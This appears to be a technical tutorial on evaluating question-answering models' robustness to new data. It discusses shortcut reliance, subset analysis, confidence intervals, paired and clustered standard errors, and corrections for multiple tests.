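Although the models lost points on Reddit and Amazon, their ranking changed little. On a graph of each model's score on new data against its score on familiar data, the points lie close to a straight line, a pattern researchers call *accuracy on the line*. For Amazon, the line accounts for 89% of the variance in the models' new scores.

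The table shows some of the scores. The last column divides the model's shortfall from 100 on Amazon by its shortfall on SQuAD.

| Reader | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Points lost | Growth in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 1.6 times |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 3.7 times |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 2.8 times |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 2.6 times |
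| BiDAF with later additions | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 2.2 times |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 1.9 times |

Better models generally lose fewer points, but their errors grow by a larger factor. Whether they are more robust therefore depends on the measure.

Not every model follows the line. On New York Times articles, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 of exact match, far more than XLNet-123 and other models with similar SQuAD scores. XLNet had the highest SQuAD score, so someone choosing a model by that score would have picked it.

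Fisch and colleagues' 2019 competition had a similar result for more varied data. Participants trained their systems on six datasets, and the organisers ranked the systems by average F1 on 12 others. The best system scored 84.1 on the development questions of the six training datasets and 72.5 on the 12 new datasets. Fisch and colleagues describe the correlation between scores on the training datasets and scores on the new ones as very strong.

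A common measure of agreement between two rankings is *Kendall's τ*. It compares every possible pair of systems. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then, without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The competition's results cover 11 systems, including two baselines, which makes 55 pairs. Only three pairs change order between the familiar and the new datasets, so τ is (52 − 3)/55, or 0.89. In all three, the systems were less than a point apart on the familiar datasets.

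A stable order is compatible with very large losses. Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, trained BERT-base on 75,000 questions from one dataset at a time. The table gives exact match for four of the datasets. (HotpotQA here has ten paragraphs from a retrieval program, not the ten in the usual distractor version.)

| Training data | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 31.8 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
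| NewsQA | 60.4 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | 52.2 | 5.2 |
| HotpotQA | 54.5 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 24.2 |

In Talmor and Berant's experiments, even the best substitute for a dataset's own training questions gave a score 31.5% lower on average. They attribute the losses to differences in the text, the wording of the questions and the kind of reasoning, and found that the losses grow as these differences add up.

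SearchQA differs from SQuAD in several of these ways at once, since it pairs clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with about 50 snippets from web searches. The SQuAD model's score of 8.4 on SearchQA is poor, but we can't tell from it which difference the model can't handle. Miller and colleagues changed only the source of the text, so their results are easier to interpret.

Mixing the training data helped. A model trained on 15,000 questions from each of five datasets did almost as well on unfamiliar datasets as a model trained on the best single dataset for each. Developers of real systems usually don't know in advance which dataset that will be.

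The largest comparison comes from Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Because a good SQuAD score usually comes with good scores elsewhere, they measured *effective robustness*, which is how far a model is above the usual trend:

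$$\text{effective robustness} = s_{\text{other}} - \beta(s_{\text{SQuAD}})$$

Here $s_{\text{other}}$ is the model's score on the other datasets and $\beta(s_{\text{SQuAD}})$ is the score that the trend predicts from its SQuAD score. The trend comes from models trained on all of SQuAD. Architecture, number of parameters and two training methods designed to improve robustness made no clear difference to effective robustness.

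Language models that answered without training on SQuAD, or with only a few examples in the prompt, were well above the trend. But the best model given examples in the prompt did only about as well on the other datasets as the best SQuAD-trained model, which scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. The prompted model's high effective robustness therefore comes from its lower SQuAD score, not from higher scores elsewhere. This isn't surprising, because SQuAD is just another new dataset to a model that wasn't trained on it.

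The trend also depends on the dataset. For models trained on SQuAD, a higher SQuAD score brought a smaller gain on SearchQA than on most other datasets, so progress on SQuAD is a weaker sign of progress on SearchQA.

### Can another dataset reveal a shortcut?

Testing on a second dataset won't expose a shortcut that works on both datasets. Similarly, a test set full of answers from the first sentence would hide the failure of the models Ko and colleagues trained on skewed data.

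*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared two rankings of ten question-answering models trained only on SQuAD. One ranking was by exact match on five other datasets, and the other was by how much the models depended on five known shortcuts. Five of the models were among the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on the website Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other five.

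The method for measuring this dependence comes from Mikula and colleagues. For each question in SQuAD's development set, a program calculates a number related to the shortcut:

- the distance between the answer and the nearest word from the question;
- the number of words that the question and the context share;
- the similarity between the question and the answer, with more weight on rare words;
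- the number of names, dates or other entities in the context that are of the kind the question asks for;
- the length of the answer.

A cut-off then splits the questions into two groups by whether the shortcut works. For the distance shortcut, Mikula and colleagues set the cut-off at seven words, which put 1,651 of the 10,570 questions in the group where BERT did worse.

A gap between the groups could be partly due to chance, so the program draws 800 questions from each group, calculates the scores, and repeats this 100 times. It then compares the low end of the better group's scores with the high end of the worse group's:

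$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{low}_{\text{better}} - \text{high}_{\text{worse}})$$

The gap is the low end of the better group's scores minus the high end of the worse group's, after leaving out the most extreme 2.5% of scores at each of those ends. If the remaining scores ran from 84 to 88 in the better group and from 74 to 79 in the worse group (invented numbers), the gap would be 84 − 79 = 5 points, although the averages would be almost ten points apart. Štefánik and colleagues express the gap as a relative drop in accuracy.

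The next table lists the ten models by their average drop across the five shortcuts. The other columns give exact match.

| Model | Average drop (%) | SQuAD | TriviaQA | SearchQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 3.61 | 89.3 | 47.9 | 35.9 | 62.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3.93 | 87.9 | 45.2 | 19.1 | 58.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 4.07 | 89.3 | 48.0 | 19.1 | 54.2 |
| T5-large | 4.65 | 86.1 | 46.4 | 21.4 | 67.8 |
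| RoBERTa-base (downloaded) | 4.76 | 85.3 | 41.2 | 24.3 | 62.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 4.83 | 84.7 | 42.3 | 27.0 | 44.1 |
| Distilled RoBERTa | 5.00 | 86.2 | 41.7 | 26.8 | 64.6 |
| RoBERTa-base (newly trained) | 5.09 | 84.8 | 40.0 | 16.2 | 62.8 |
| ELECTRA-base | 5.19 | 84.2 | 38.5 | 18.5 | 60.1 |
| BERT-base | 7.15 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 19.4 | 45.9 |

The TriviaQA scores mostly fall as the drop grows, but the Natural Questions scores are hardly related to it. On Natural Questions, only 25 of the 45 pairs of models are in the expected order (τ = 0.11).

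Štefánik and colleagues report slightly different figures because they average the models' ranks on the five shortcuts instead of the drops. A τ of 1 would mean that the higher a model scores on a dataset, the less it depends on the shortcuts.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Kendall's τ with the shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD development set | 0.70 |
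| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 |

These values come from the paper's chart of all the correlations. A later summary table gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, a dataset of questions that crowdworkers wrote to fool a model.

Testing on Natural Questions or SearchQA was thus less informative about these shortcuts than ordinary SQuAD testing. T5-large ranks first on both Natural Questions and NewsQA, although its average drop is 29% larger than ELECTRA-large's (the paper's text says 23%). But ELECTRA-large still ranks first on SearchQA, which has a low overall correlation, so a dataset's correlation doesn't determine whether the right model ranks first on it.

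### How firm are these correlations?

With only ten models, two unrelated rankings have a τ between about −0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of cases. The results for Natural Questions and SearchQA are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. The difference between TriviaQA's 0.81 and SQuAD's 0.70 amounts to two or three pairs of models, too few to conclude that TriviaQA is the better test.

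SQuAD also has an advantage because the researchers measured the drops on the same development questions that they used for the SQuAD ranking. A model that fails where a shortcut doesn't work therefore loses points in both rankings. This could explain part of SQuAD's lead over Natural Questions, but not the high values for TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA, whose questions are different.

Some of the measured drops may not come from shortcuts, because one group of questions can be harder than another. SQuAD's development questions have answers from several people, so Mikula and colleagues could apply the same test to humans. Only answer length made a considerable difference to human performance, probably because people find it harder to agree on where a long answer begins and ends. Most models had a similar gap between short and long answers.

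Answer length causes the largest drop for all ten models in Štefánik and colleagues' comparison, and its τ with the Natural Questions ranking is −0.47. For the other four shortcuts, τ ranges from 0.11 to 0.29. Answer length therefore partly explains the low overall τ, but Natural Questions would be a weak test even without it.

The five shortcuts did not include answer position. It was on Mikula and colleagues' list of seven, but Štefánik and colleagues kept only those with a significant effect on most of their models. Its absence makes sense, since BERT trained on all of SQuAD had shown no position bias. But it means we can't tell from the study whether another dataset would expose one.

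To find out whether the datasets share shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on each one and measured its drops on SQuAD's development set. The average drop was 16.2% after training on SearchQA and 15.3% after training on TriviaQA, compared with 2.8% to 3.2% for the other four datasets, including SQuAD itself. They conclude that the datasets have the same types of shortcut. The large drops could also occur because models trained on trivia questions are worse at SQuAD generally and lose most on its harder questions.

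TriviaQA therefore ranks models well by their use of shortcuts, even though a model trained on it depends heavily on them. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear explanation. They suspect that SearchQA and Natural Questions are poor tests because scores on them could depend on how well a model handles their unusual formats, such as markers between sections of the context.

Averaging over many datasets doesn't solve the problem. The average score had a τ of 0.76, no better than AdversarialQA alone, and the published average includes SQuAD.

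### Higher scores without fewer shortcuts

The choice of test also affects which repairs seem to work. Mikula and colleagues applied three repairs to BERT-base trained on SQuAD, targeting six shortcuts one at a time. *Resampling* repeats training questions from the smaller group until both groups are the same size. *Learned mixing* is the method Ko and colleagues used against position bias. *Confidence regularisation* trains the model to be less certain on examples that a biased model finds easy.

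The table shows the average change in F1 on three other datasets, calculated from the published results for the six shortcuts.

| Repair | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Learned mixing | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 |

By these scores, confidence regularisation is the best repair and learned mixing is by far the worst. But learned mixing reduced the models' dependence on the shortcuts the most on average, and only resampling reduced it every time. When Mikula and colleagues used confidence regularisation against the distance shortcut, the average F1 on the three datasets rose by 2.8 points, but the gap between the two groups of SQuAD questions grew by 1.1 points. So the higher scores can't have come from weaker dependence on the shortcut.

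The three repair methods differ mostly on Natural Questions, the dataset that later had the lowest correlation with shortcut use. They would have looked almost the same if the researchers had tested only on AdversarialQA. Small differences may not be reliable, because the researchers did only one training run per setting and tuned learned mixing and confidence regularisation only for the distance shortcut.

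They also tested T0, a language model not trained on SQuAD, and it depended on the shortcuts even more than the SQuAD-trained models did. Flan-T5, trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, came close to the human level on average. So Awadalla and colleagues' finding that models without SQuAD training are more robust doesn't mean that such models avoid shortcuts.

### Opposite trends within one dataset

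A new dataset can also contain several kinds of example, with different models doing well on different kinds. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for large subsets on which the models that score higher on familiar data score lower.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Three models answer ten new questions:

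| Model | Accuracy on familiar data | First six questions | Last four questions | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2 correct | 3 correct | 50% |
| B | 80% | 4 correct | 2 correct | 60% |
| C | 90% | 6 correct | 1 correct | 70% |

Model C scores best overall but worst on the last four questions. Model A is the best choice for someone who needs answers to questions like those, though they couldn't tell that from the results on the familiar data or from the overall score on the new data.

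The researchers' method, OODSelect, searches for such a subset automatically. It starts with a table that records which of many models classified each new example correctly. Let $a_{\text{ID}}$ be the list of the models' accuracies on familiar data, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the subset includes example $j$ and 0 otherwise. The program looks for the subset of a chosen size $S$ with the lowest correlation:

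$$\min_s\ \text{corr}\big(a_{\text{ID}},\ a_{\text{OOD}}(s)\big) \quad \text{with } \sum_j s_j = S$$

Here $a_{\text{OOD}}(s)$ is the list of the models' accuracies on the chosen examples. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the program lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, gradually adjusts the values to lower the correlation, and adds a penalty if their sum moves away from $S$.

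Researchers trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. They used images from four collections for training and tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all these test images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the familiar collections and their accuracy on the new one was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 test images (77%), the correlation was −0.60.

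The paper's detailed results give −0.46 (standard error 0.14) for the same subset size, with no explanation of the difference. With 50,000 images the correlation was −0.83, and with 60,000 it was close to zero. The exact correlation at 55,000 is therefore uncertain, but the trend is clearly negative in well over half of the images.

A negative correlation alone doesn't mean that the better models fail badly on the 55,000-image subset, because the differences in accuracy between models there could be fairly small. The full set still has a positive trend, so the trend on the other 16,433 images must outweigh the one on the subset. With a correlation of −0.60 on the subset, this requires accuracy to vary between models at least about twice as much on the smaller group as on the larger one. This estimate treats the correlations as if they applied to plain accuracies, although the researchers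 transformed the accuracies first.

### Would a search always find something?

A program that searches through many subsets for a bad one might find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by using 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to select the best settings and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlation. If the subset only reflected accidental errors of the first group, the negative trend should disappear in the last group.

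The correlation weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers used entirely different families of architecture for choosing and testing, so the result isn't just a chance pattern in one group of models.

They compared the chosen subsets with two others of the same size. The table gives the correlations for the X-rays.

| Images in subset | OODSelect | Random images | Images that most models got wrong |
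|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 25,000 | −0.98 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Random subsets had nearly the same positive trend as the full set. Choosing the hardest 7,500 images produced a moderate negative correlation, but choosing the hardest 50,000 produced a strong positive one, so difficulty alone can't explain the results for the large subsets.

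The search also worked less well on some datasets than on others. In PACS, a dataset of objects in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of 3,929 images. This suggests that the method can't produce a large subset of this kind from just any data.

The controls don't rule out mislabelled X-rays as another explanation for the negative trend. If an X-ray shows an abnormality but is labelled normal, a good model loses a point for detecting it, while a poor model gains one for missing it. Such images would produce a negative trend in any group of models, including those held back for the final test. The comparison with the hardest images only partly addresses this, because some models would be marked right on the mislabelled images.

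Salaudeen and colleagues also held back some models but no images, choosing the subset from the same 71,433 images on which they measured its correlation. To check whether the pattern holds for new patients, they could train a program to recognise the chosen images, then test the models on new images that the program selects.

This is harder because the subset mostly lacks a clear description. One group of lung-lining conditions appears in 68% of the 55,000 images, compared with 61% of the full set, and other recorded attributes differ by less. The share of images without any finding is almost the same. The researchers had no such information for most of the other datasets, and AI-generated descriptions were not reliable. A hospital would therefore struggle to tell which of its own patients belong to the subset.

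None of the data involved question answering. The only text dataset, CivilComments, labels online comments as toxic or not. The correlation was 0.98 for all 52,823 comments and −0.96 for a subset of 25,000, so the pattern isn't limited to images. But classifying comments is a very different task from finding an answer in a text, and there may be no comparable subset in SQuAD or Natural Questions.

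The same search on reading-comprehension data would need hundreds of models' answers to every question. Awadalla and colleagues published their evaluations of more than 350 models. Those evaluations might be enough for a first attempt if they include the individual answers.

It would also be hard to say which data are familiar to current general language models. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested models trained on images and text together, without further training, the correlations on the chosen subsets were strongly positive. They caution that this isn't evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

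## How should a subset test be built and read?

Salaudeen and colleagues used a program to find tens of thousands of X-rays on which the better models did worse, but its output gave little information about what those images had in common. Researchers who already suspect that a particular property affects performance, such as the position of the answer, can define the subsets themselves. They then have to choose between cross-subset training, subset scoring and a controlled test.

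### What each design can show

| Design | What differs between two scores | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-subset training | The training examples | What a model learns from one kind of example | Whether a model trained on everything has the same weakness |
| Subset scoring | The test questions | Where a finished model scores lower | Why it scores lower there |
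| Controlled test | One property of the context | Whether that property affects the score | Whether the effect is as large in natural documents |

Testing a model trained on one subset can't replace testing a model trained on the full dataset. When BERT was trained only on SQuAD questions with first-sentence answers, it scored 12 F1 on questions with later answers. When it was trained on all of SQuAD, it scored about 88.6 F1 on both groups, so the weakness in the first result doesn't apply to an ordinary SQuAD model.

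Subset scoring showed that the ordinary model did worse when the answer was far from any word the passage shared with the question. But it couldn't separate the effect of distance from the difficulty of those questions.

A controlled test can isolate the effect of context length or answer position because the questions stay the same, but its contexts are artificial. Some are mostly about llamas or consist of 30,000 spaces, and few people need answers from texts like these. The choice of filler also matters, since DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was almost flat across answer positions in one test and U-shaped in another.

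Subset scoring takes the least work of the designs, because it only requires sorting answers the model has already given. It makes sense to start there and then run a controlled test on whatever looks weak. Cross-subset training helps determine whether the training data caused the weakness, but outsiders can't retrain a large commercial model from scratch.

Any of these designs can give misleading results if the model can answer some questions without the context, so it helps to also ask every question without it, as Xia did.

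### Choosing the properties and cut-offs

If a researcher tries cut-offs of 400, 500 and 600 words for a "long" context and reports the one with the largest gap, part of that gap is luck. The same is true if they test many properties and report the one with the largest gap.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, give an example of how large this effect can be. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of long texts, and split the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. In the discovery set, they compared error rates on examples with and without each of 34 properties, and for 20 properties the rates differed by at least ten percentage points. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on examples with many names than on the others. In the holdout set, it was only 5 points lower.

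To avoid this, Repantis and colleagues fix the list of properties and the rule for cut-offs before they look at any errors in the discovery set. For instance, a question counts as long if it has more words than the median question. They can calculate that median from the texts alone.

A median cut-off is easy to set in advance, but it can hide most of an effect. In the 2023 test with 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy varied by 22 points across five answer positions. If each position were equally common and the middle group were split evenly between the two halves, accuracy would average 64.0% in the front half and 58.2% in the back half, a gap of about 6 points.

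Dividing answer positions into several bands, such as fifths of the context, would reveal the U shape. Length bands should cover the range of context lengths people will give the model. Lyu and colleagues' long contexts were only 1.8 times as long as their short ones, so their results don't show the effect of a tenfold increase.

More bands mean fewer questions in each. Five question types, five length bands and five position bands give 125 combinations. SQuAD's 10,570 development questions would average about 85 per combination, and some combinations would have fewer. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for this kind of analysis, lets users set a minimum subset size and limit how many properties are combined.

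*SureMap* (2024) explains that a very small subset's own average is unbiased but very noisy, while the average over all questions is much less noisy but wrong for any subset that differs from the whole. Statistical models can combine the two. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 examples. However, these estimates use data from related groups, so a weakness that occurs only in one rare combination of characteristics could be hard to see.

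### Separating properties that occur together

Lyu and colleagues' NewsQA subsets differed in several properties at once. In the group with answers near the front, 37% of the questions were about people, compared with 23% in the back group. Suppose a model scores 75 on questions about people and 60 on all others, wherever the answer is (the scores are invented). Its averages would be

$$0.37 \times 75 + 0.63 \times 60 = 65.6 \qquad 0.23 \times 75 + 0.77 \times 60 = 63.5$$

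The groups differ by about two points, even though position has no effect on this model. *Reweighting* removes the difference by giving both groups the same mix of questions:

$$\text{adjusted gap} = \sum_k w_k \left(s_k^{\text{front}} - s_k^{\text{back}}\right)$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of question type $k$ in the chosen mix, and the two scores are for that type only. In the example, each difference is zero, so the adjusted gap is also zero. *Matching* serves the same purpose by discarding questions until both groups have the same mix. It is simpler but leaves fewer questions.

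Both methods need enough questions of every type in both groups, and they can only adjust for recorded properties. If answers late in the passage also tend to come from worse-written articles, reweighting by question type won't correct for that.

Researchers who write their own contexts can avoid the problem by combining the properties evenly. Repantis and colleagues did this in a second test of Claude Haiku 4.5, with 160 questions about linked tables of staff, projects and renewal codes. They varied five properties, including how many lookups a question needs, whether the tables contain confusing rows and whether the needed rows come late in their tables. The reported error rates fit a design in which each property is present in half of the questions and the pairs of properties are also balanced.

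The model was wrong on 65% of questions with long lookup chains and 7.5% of those with short ones. It was wrong on 22.5% of questions when the needed rows came late and 50% otherwise. Late rows were equally common with long and short chains, so chain length can't explain the difference by row position.

Overlapping subsets still need careful reading. Six patterns passed all of the researchers' checks, and five of them involve long chains. One of these five combines a long chain with confusing rows and has an error rate of 62.5%. The rate for long chains in general is 65%, so this pattern isn't evidence that the confusing rows did any harm.

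### What to compare a low score with

A model trained on a subset should be compared with one trained on a random sample of equal size, as in Ko and colleagues' SQuAD experiment. Otherwise, a drop in performance may simply come from having less training data.

For a finished model, the comparison should show how much harder the subset is for a competent reader. With human scores on the same questions, the weakness specific to the model is

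$$(\text{model}_{\text{rest}} - \text{model}_{\text{subset}}) - (\text{human}_{\text{rest}} - \text{human}_{\text{subset}})$$

The same subtraction works between two test sets. XLNet's score fell 13.4 points from SQuAD to Amazon reviews and the human score fell 3.0, so 10.4 points of XLNet's drop can't be explained by the reviews being harder for people. This only works if human scores on both sets are far enough below 100% for a difference in difficulty to show.

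Human scores are expensive to collect, so tests of context length and answer position can instead compare against the model's own score when it is given only the evidence. If the model gets a question wrong even then, the long context isn't the cause.

### How precise is a subset score?

A subset score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If each answer is simply right or wrong, $n$ is the number of questions and $p$ the share that the model gets right, the *standard error* is

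$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if the researchers drew new questions of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score. In repeated tests, intervals calculated this way should contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the estimate is 5.7 percentage points for a subset of 50 questions and 1.3 points for 1,000. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so 20 times as many questions make the estimate only about 4.5 times as precise.

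The formula works for exact match. For F1, where an answer can get partial credit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that the technical report on the Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula for F1 as well, which tends to make the intervals too wide. (This is a different Miller from the one behind the new SQuAD test sets.)

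For small subsets, the simple interval is usually too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The method breaks down completely when a model gets everything right, because the standard error is then zero. As one alternative, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*:

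$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z = 1.96$. The extra terms pull the estimate towards 50% and matter less as $n$ grows.

| Correct answers | Standard error (points) | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 5.7 | 68.9% to 91.1% | 67.0% to 88.8% |
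| 800 of 1,000 | 1.3 | 77.5% to 82.5% | 77.4% to 82.4% |

### Is the gap between two subsets real?

The difference between two separate subsets has a larger standard error than either score:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 questions with short contexts and 70% on 50 questions with long ones. The standard errors are 1.3 and 6.5 points, which gives a standard error of 6.6 points for the difference. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap therefore runs from about −3 to 23 points, which is compatible with both no loss and a very serious one. With 1,000 long-context questions, the interval would be 6 to 14 points.

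Researchers should compare the model's score on the subset with its score on the other questions, not with its overall score, which includes the subset and so isn't independent of it.

It is better to work out the number of questions beforehand. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, each subset needs about 290 questions. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 per subset.

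### When the questions are the same

In a controlled test, the model answers every question twice, for example with the evidence at the start and then in the middle. A *paired* test compares the two results for each question. The model gets most questions right both times or wrong both times, and these don't show any effect of position, so only the questions whose result changes count.

Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 questions right with the evidence at the start and 150 right with it in the middle. Fifteen questions went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. If $b$ and $c$ are these two numbers, then

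$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n} = 5 \text{ points} \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval is 0.7 to 9.3 points. If the researchers had ignored the pairing, the standard error would have been 4.2 points and the interval −3.2 to 13.2.

*McNemar's test* calculates how often a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur if changes in both directions were equally likely. This is the chance of getting at least 15 heads or at least 15 tails in 20 coin tosses, which is 4.1%, just below the usual limit of 5%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides this test and several others in a free software library that works from a table of individual answers.

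Pairing also helps when two models answer the same questions. In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions, but the paper's formula gives only about 730 with the example's correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. Miller also assumes that the researchers know each model's exact probability of answering correctly. If they have only one right-or-wrong answer per question from each model, the same formula gives about 3,600 questions.

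### Questions that share a passage

All these formulas treat the questions as independent, but SQuAD has several questions for each paragraph. If a model misunderstands a paragraph, it may get all of them wrong. Miller corrects for this with a *clustered* standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_C^2}}{n}$$

Each of the $C$ passages has its own $d$, calculated by subtracting the overall average from the score on each question about that passage and adding up the differences. These differences largely cancel out if the model did well on some of the questions and badly on others, but they accumulate if it did well or badly on all of them. The error therefore grows when results from the same passage are similar.

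For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. Those 9,622 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading-comprehension benchmark, which has three or four questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10. If the 1,000 questions in the earlier example were as strongly clustered as DROP's, their standard error would rise from 1.3 to 3.9 points.

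The correction is unreliable when there are few passages. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered tests, only a Bayesian model of the clusters produced intervals with the right coverage. If some questions are held out, all the questions about one passage should go into the same set, or the holdout check isn't a fresh test.

Cross-subset training has another source of noise, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty only by repeating the training, even if they test each model on thousands of questions.

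### Twenty subsets and one false alarm

At the 5% level, a test of a subset with no real weakness gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the limit by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then needs a p-value of 0.25% or less, which reduces the probability of any false alarm to about 4.9%. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit.

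The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is more lenient. Instead of trying to prevent every false alarm, it limits their expected share among the reported findings. It sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)} \leq \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $r$ whose p-value is at most $rq/m$. It then reports the first $r$ findings, where $q$ is the tolerated expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and all the others are above 0.05. Without correction, four subsets would look weak at the 0.05 level. Benjamini–Hochberg with $q = 0.05$ keeps two of them, while Bonferroni and Holm at the 0.05 level each keep one.

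The number of tests to correct for includes every subset the researchers examined, even those they don't mention. In a case study, Chandrahas ranked nine language models by their published accuracy on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant before Holm's correction but not after it, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The case study had only overall accuracies, so it couldn't pair the models' answers to each question, which might have kept some of these gaps significant.

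These corrections make it harder to detect real weaknesses, especially in small tests. Repantis and colleagues confirmed no weak subset of MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need several passages, or of LongBench v2. They also simulated tests of the same size with one real weakness built in. When the true gap was 10 points, their procedure confirmed it in 3.7% of simulations for MuSiQue and 1.5% for LongBench v2. The gap had to be about 37 points for MuSiQue and 47 for LongBench v2 to have an 80% chance of being confirmed. Failing to confirm a weak subset in a test like this is therefore very little evidence of robustness.

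### Programs that search for weak subsets

Researchers can't test a property that nobody has thought of, and *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that it is often hard to know in advance which groups matter. It also notes that early programs that searched for such groups depended on having the right labels in the data. Newer programs create their own labels.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill each question requires, then groups similar descriptions into a tree of broader and narrower skills. It then searches down the tree for branches where the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen level. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

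Other programs start from examples that the model got wrong. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work of checking whether errors belong together by having the program choose which ones a person checks. For several groups of errors in classifying toxic comments, this method needed only 2% to 10% of the available labels.

Searching for weak subsets makes the problem of multiple tests worse. Zeng and colleagues test every branch they visit without correcting for the number of tests, and suggest allowing for this when choosing the accuracy level. On LongBench v2, the established search program SliceLine found a subset on which Claude Haiku 4.5 got 93% of the questions wrong. The subset combines a short context, many words shared between question and context, and few names. The high error rate may reflect a real weakness, or it may have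 arisen by chance because the search covered a great many combinations.

Such a result is a good reason to collect new questions of that kind and test the model on them. The original questions can't serve as the test, because they will always show the pattern that was found in them. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) still lists deciding when a subgroup is reproducible as one of the field's recurring problems.

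### Can a difficult split stand in for new data?

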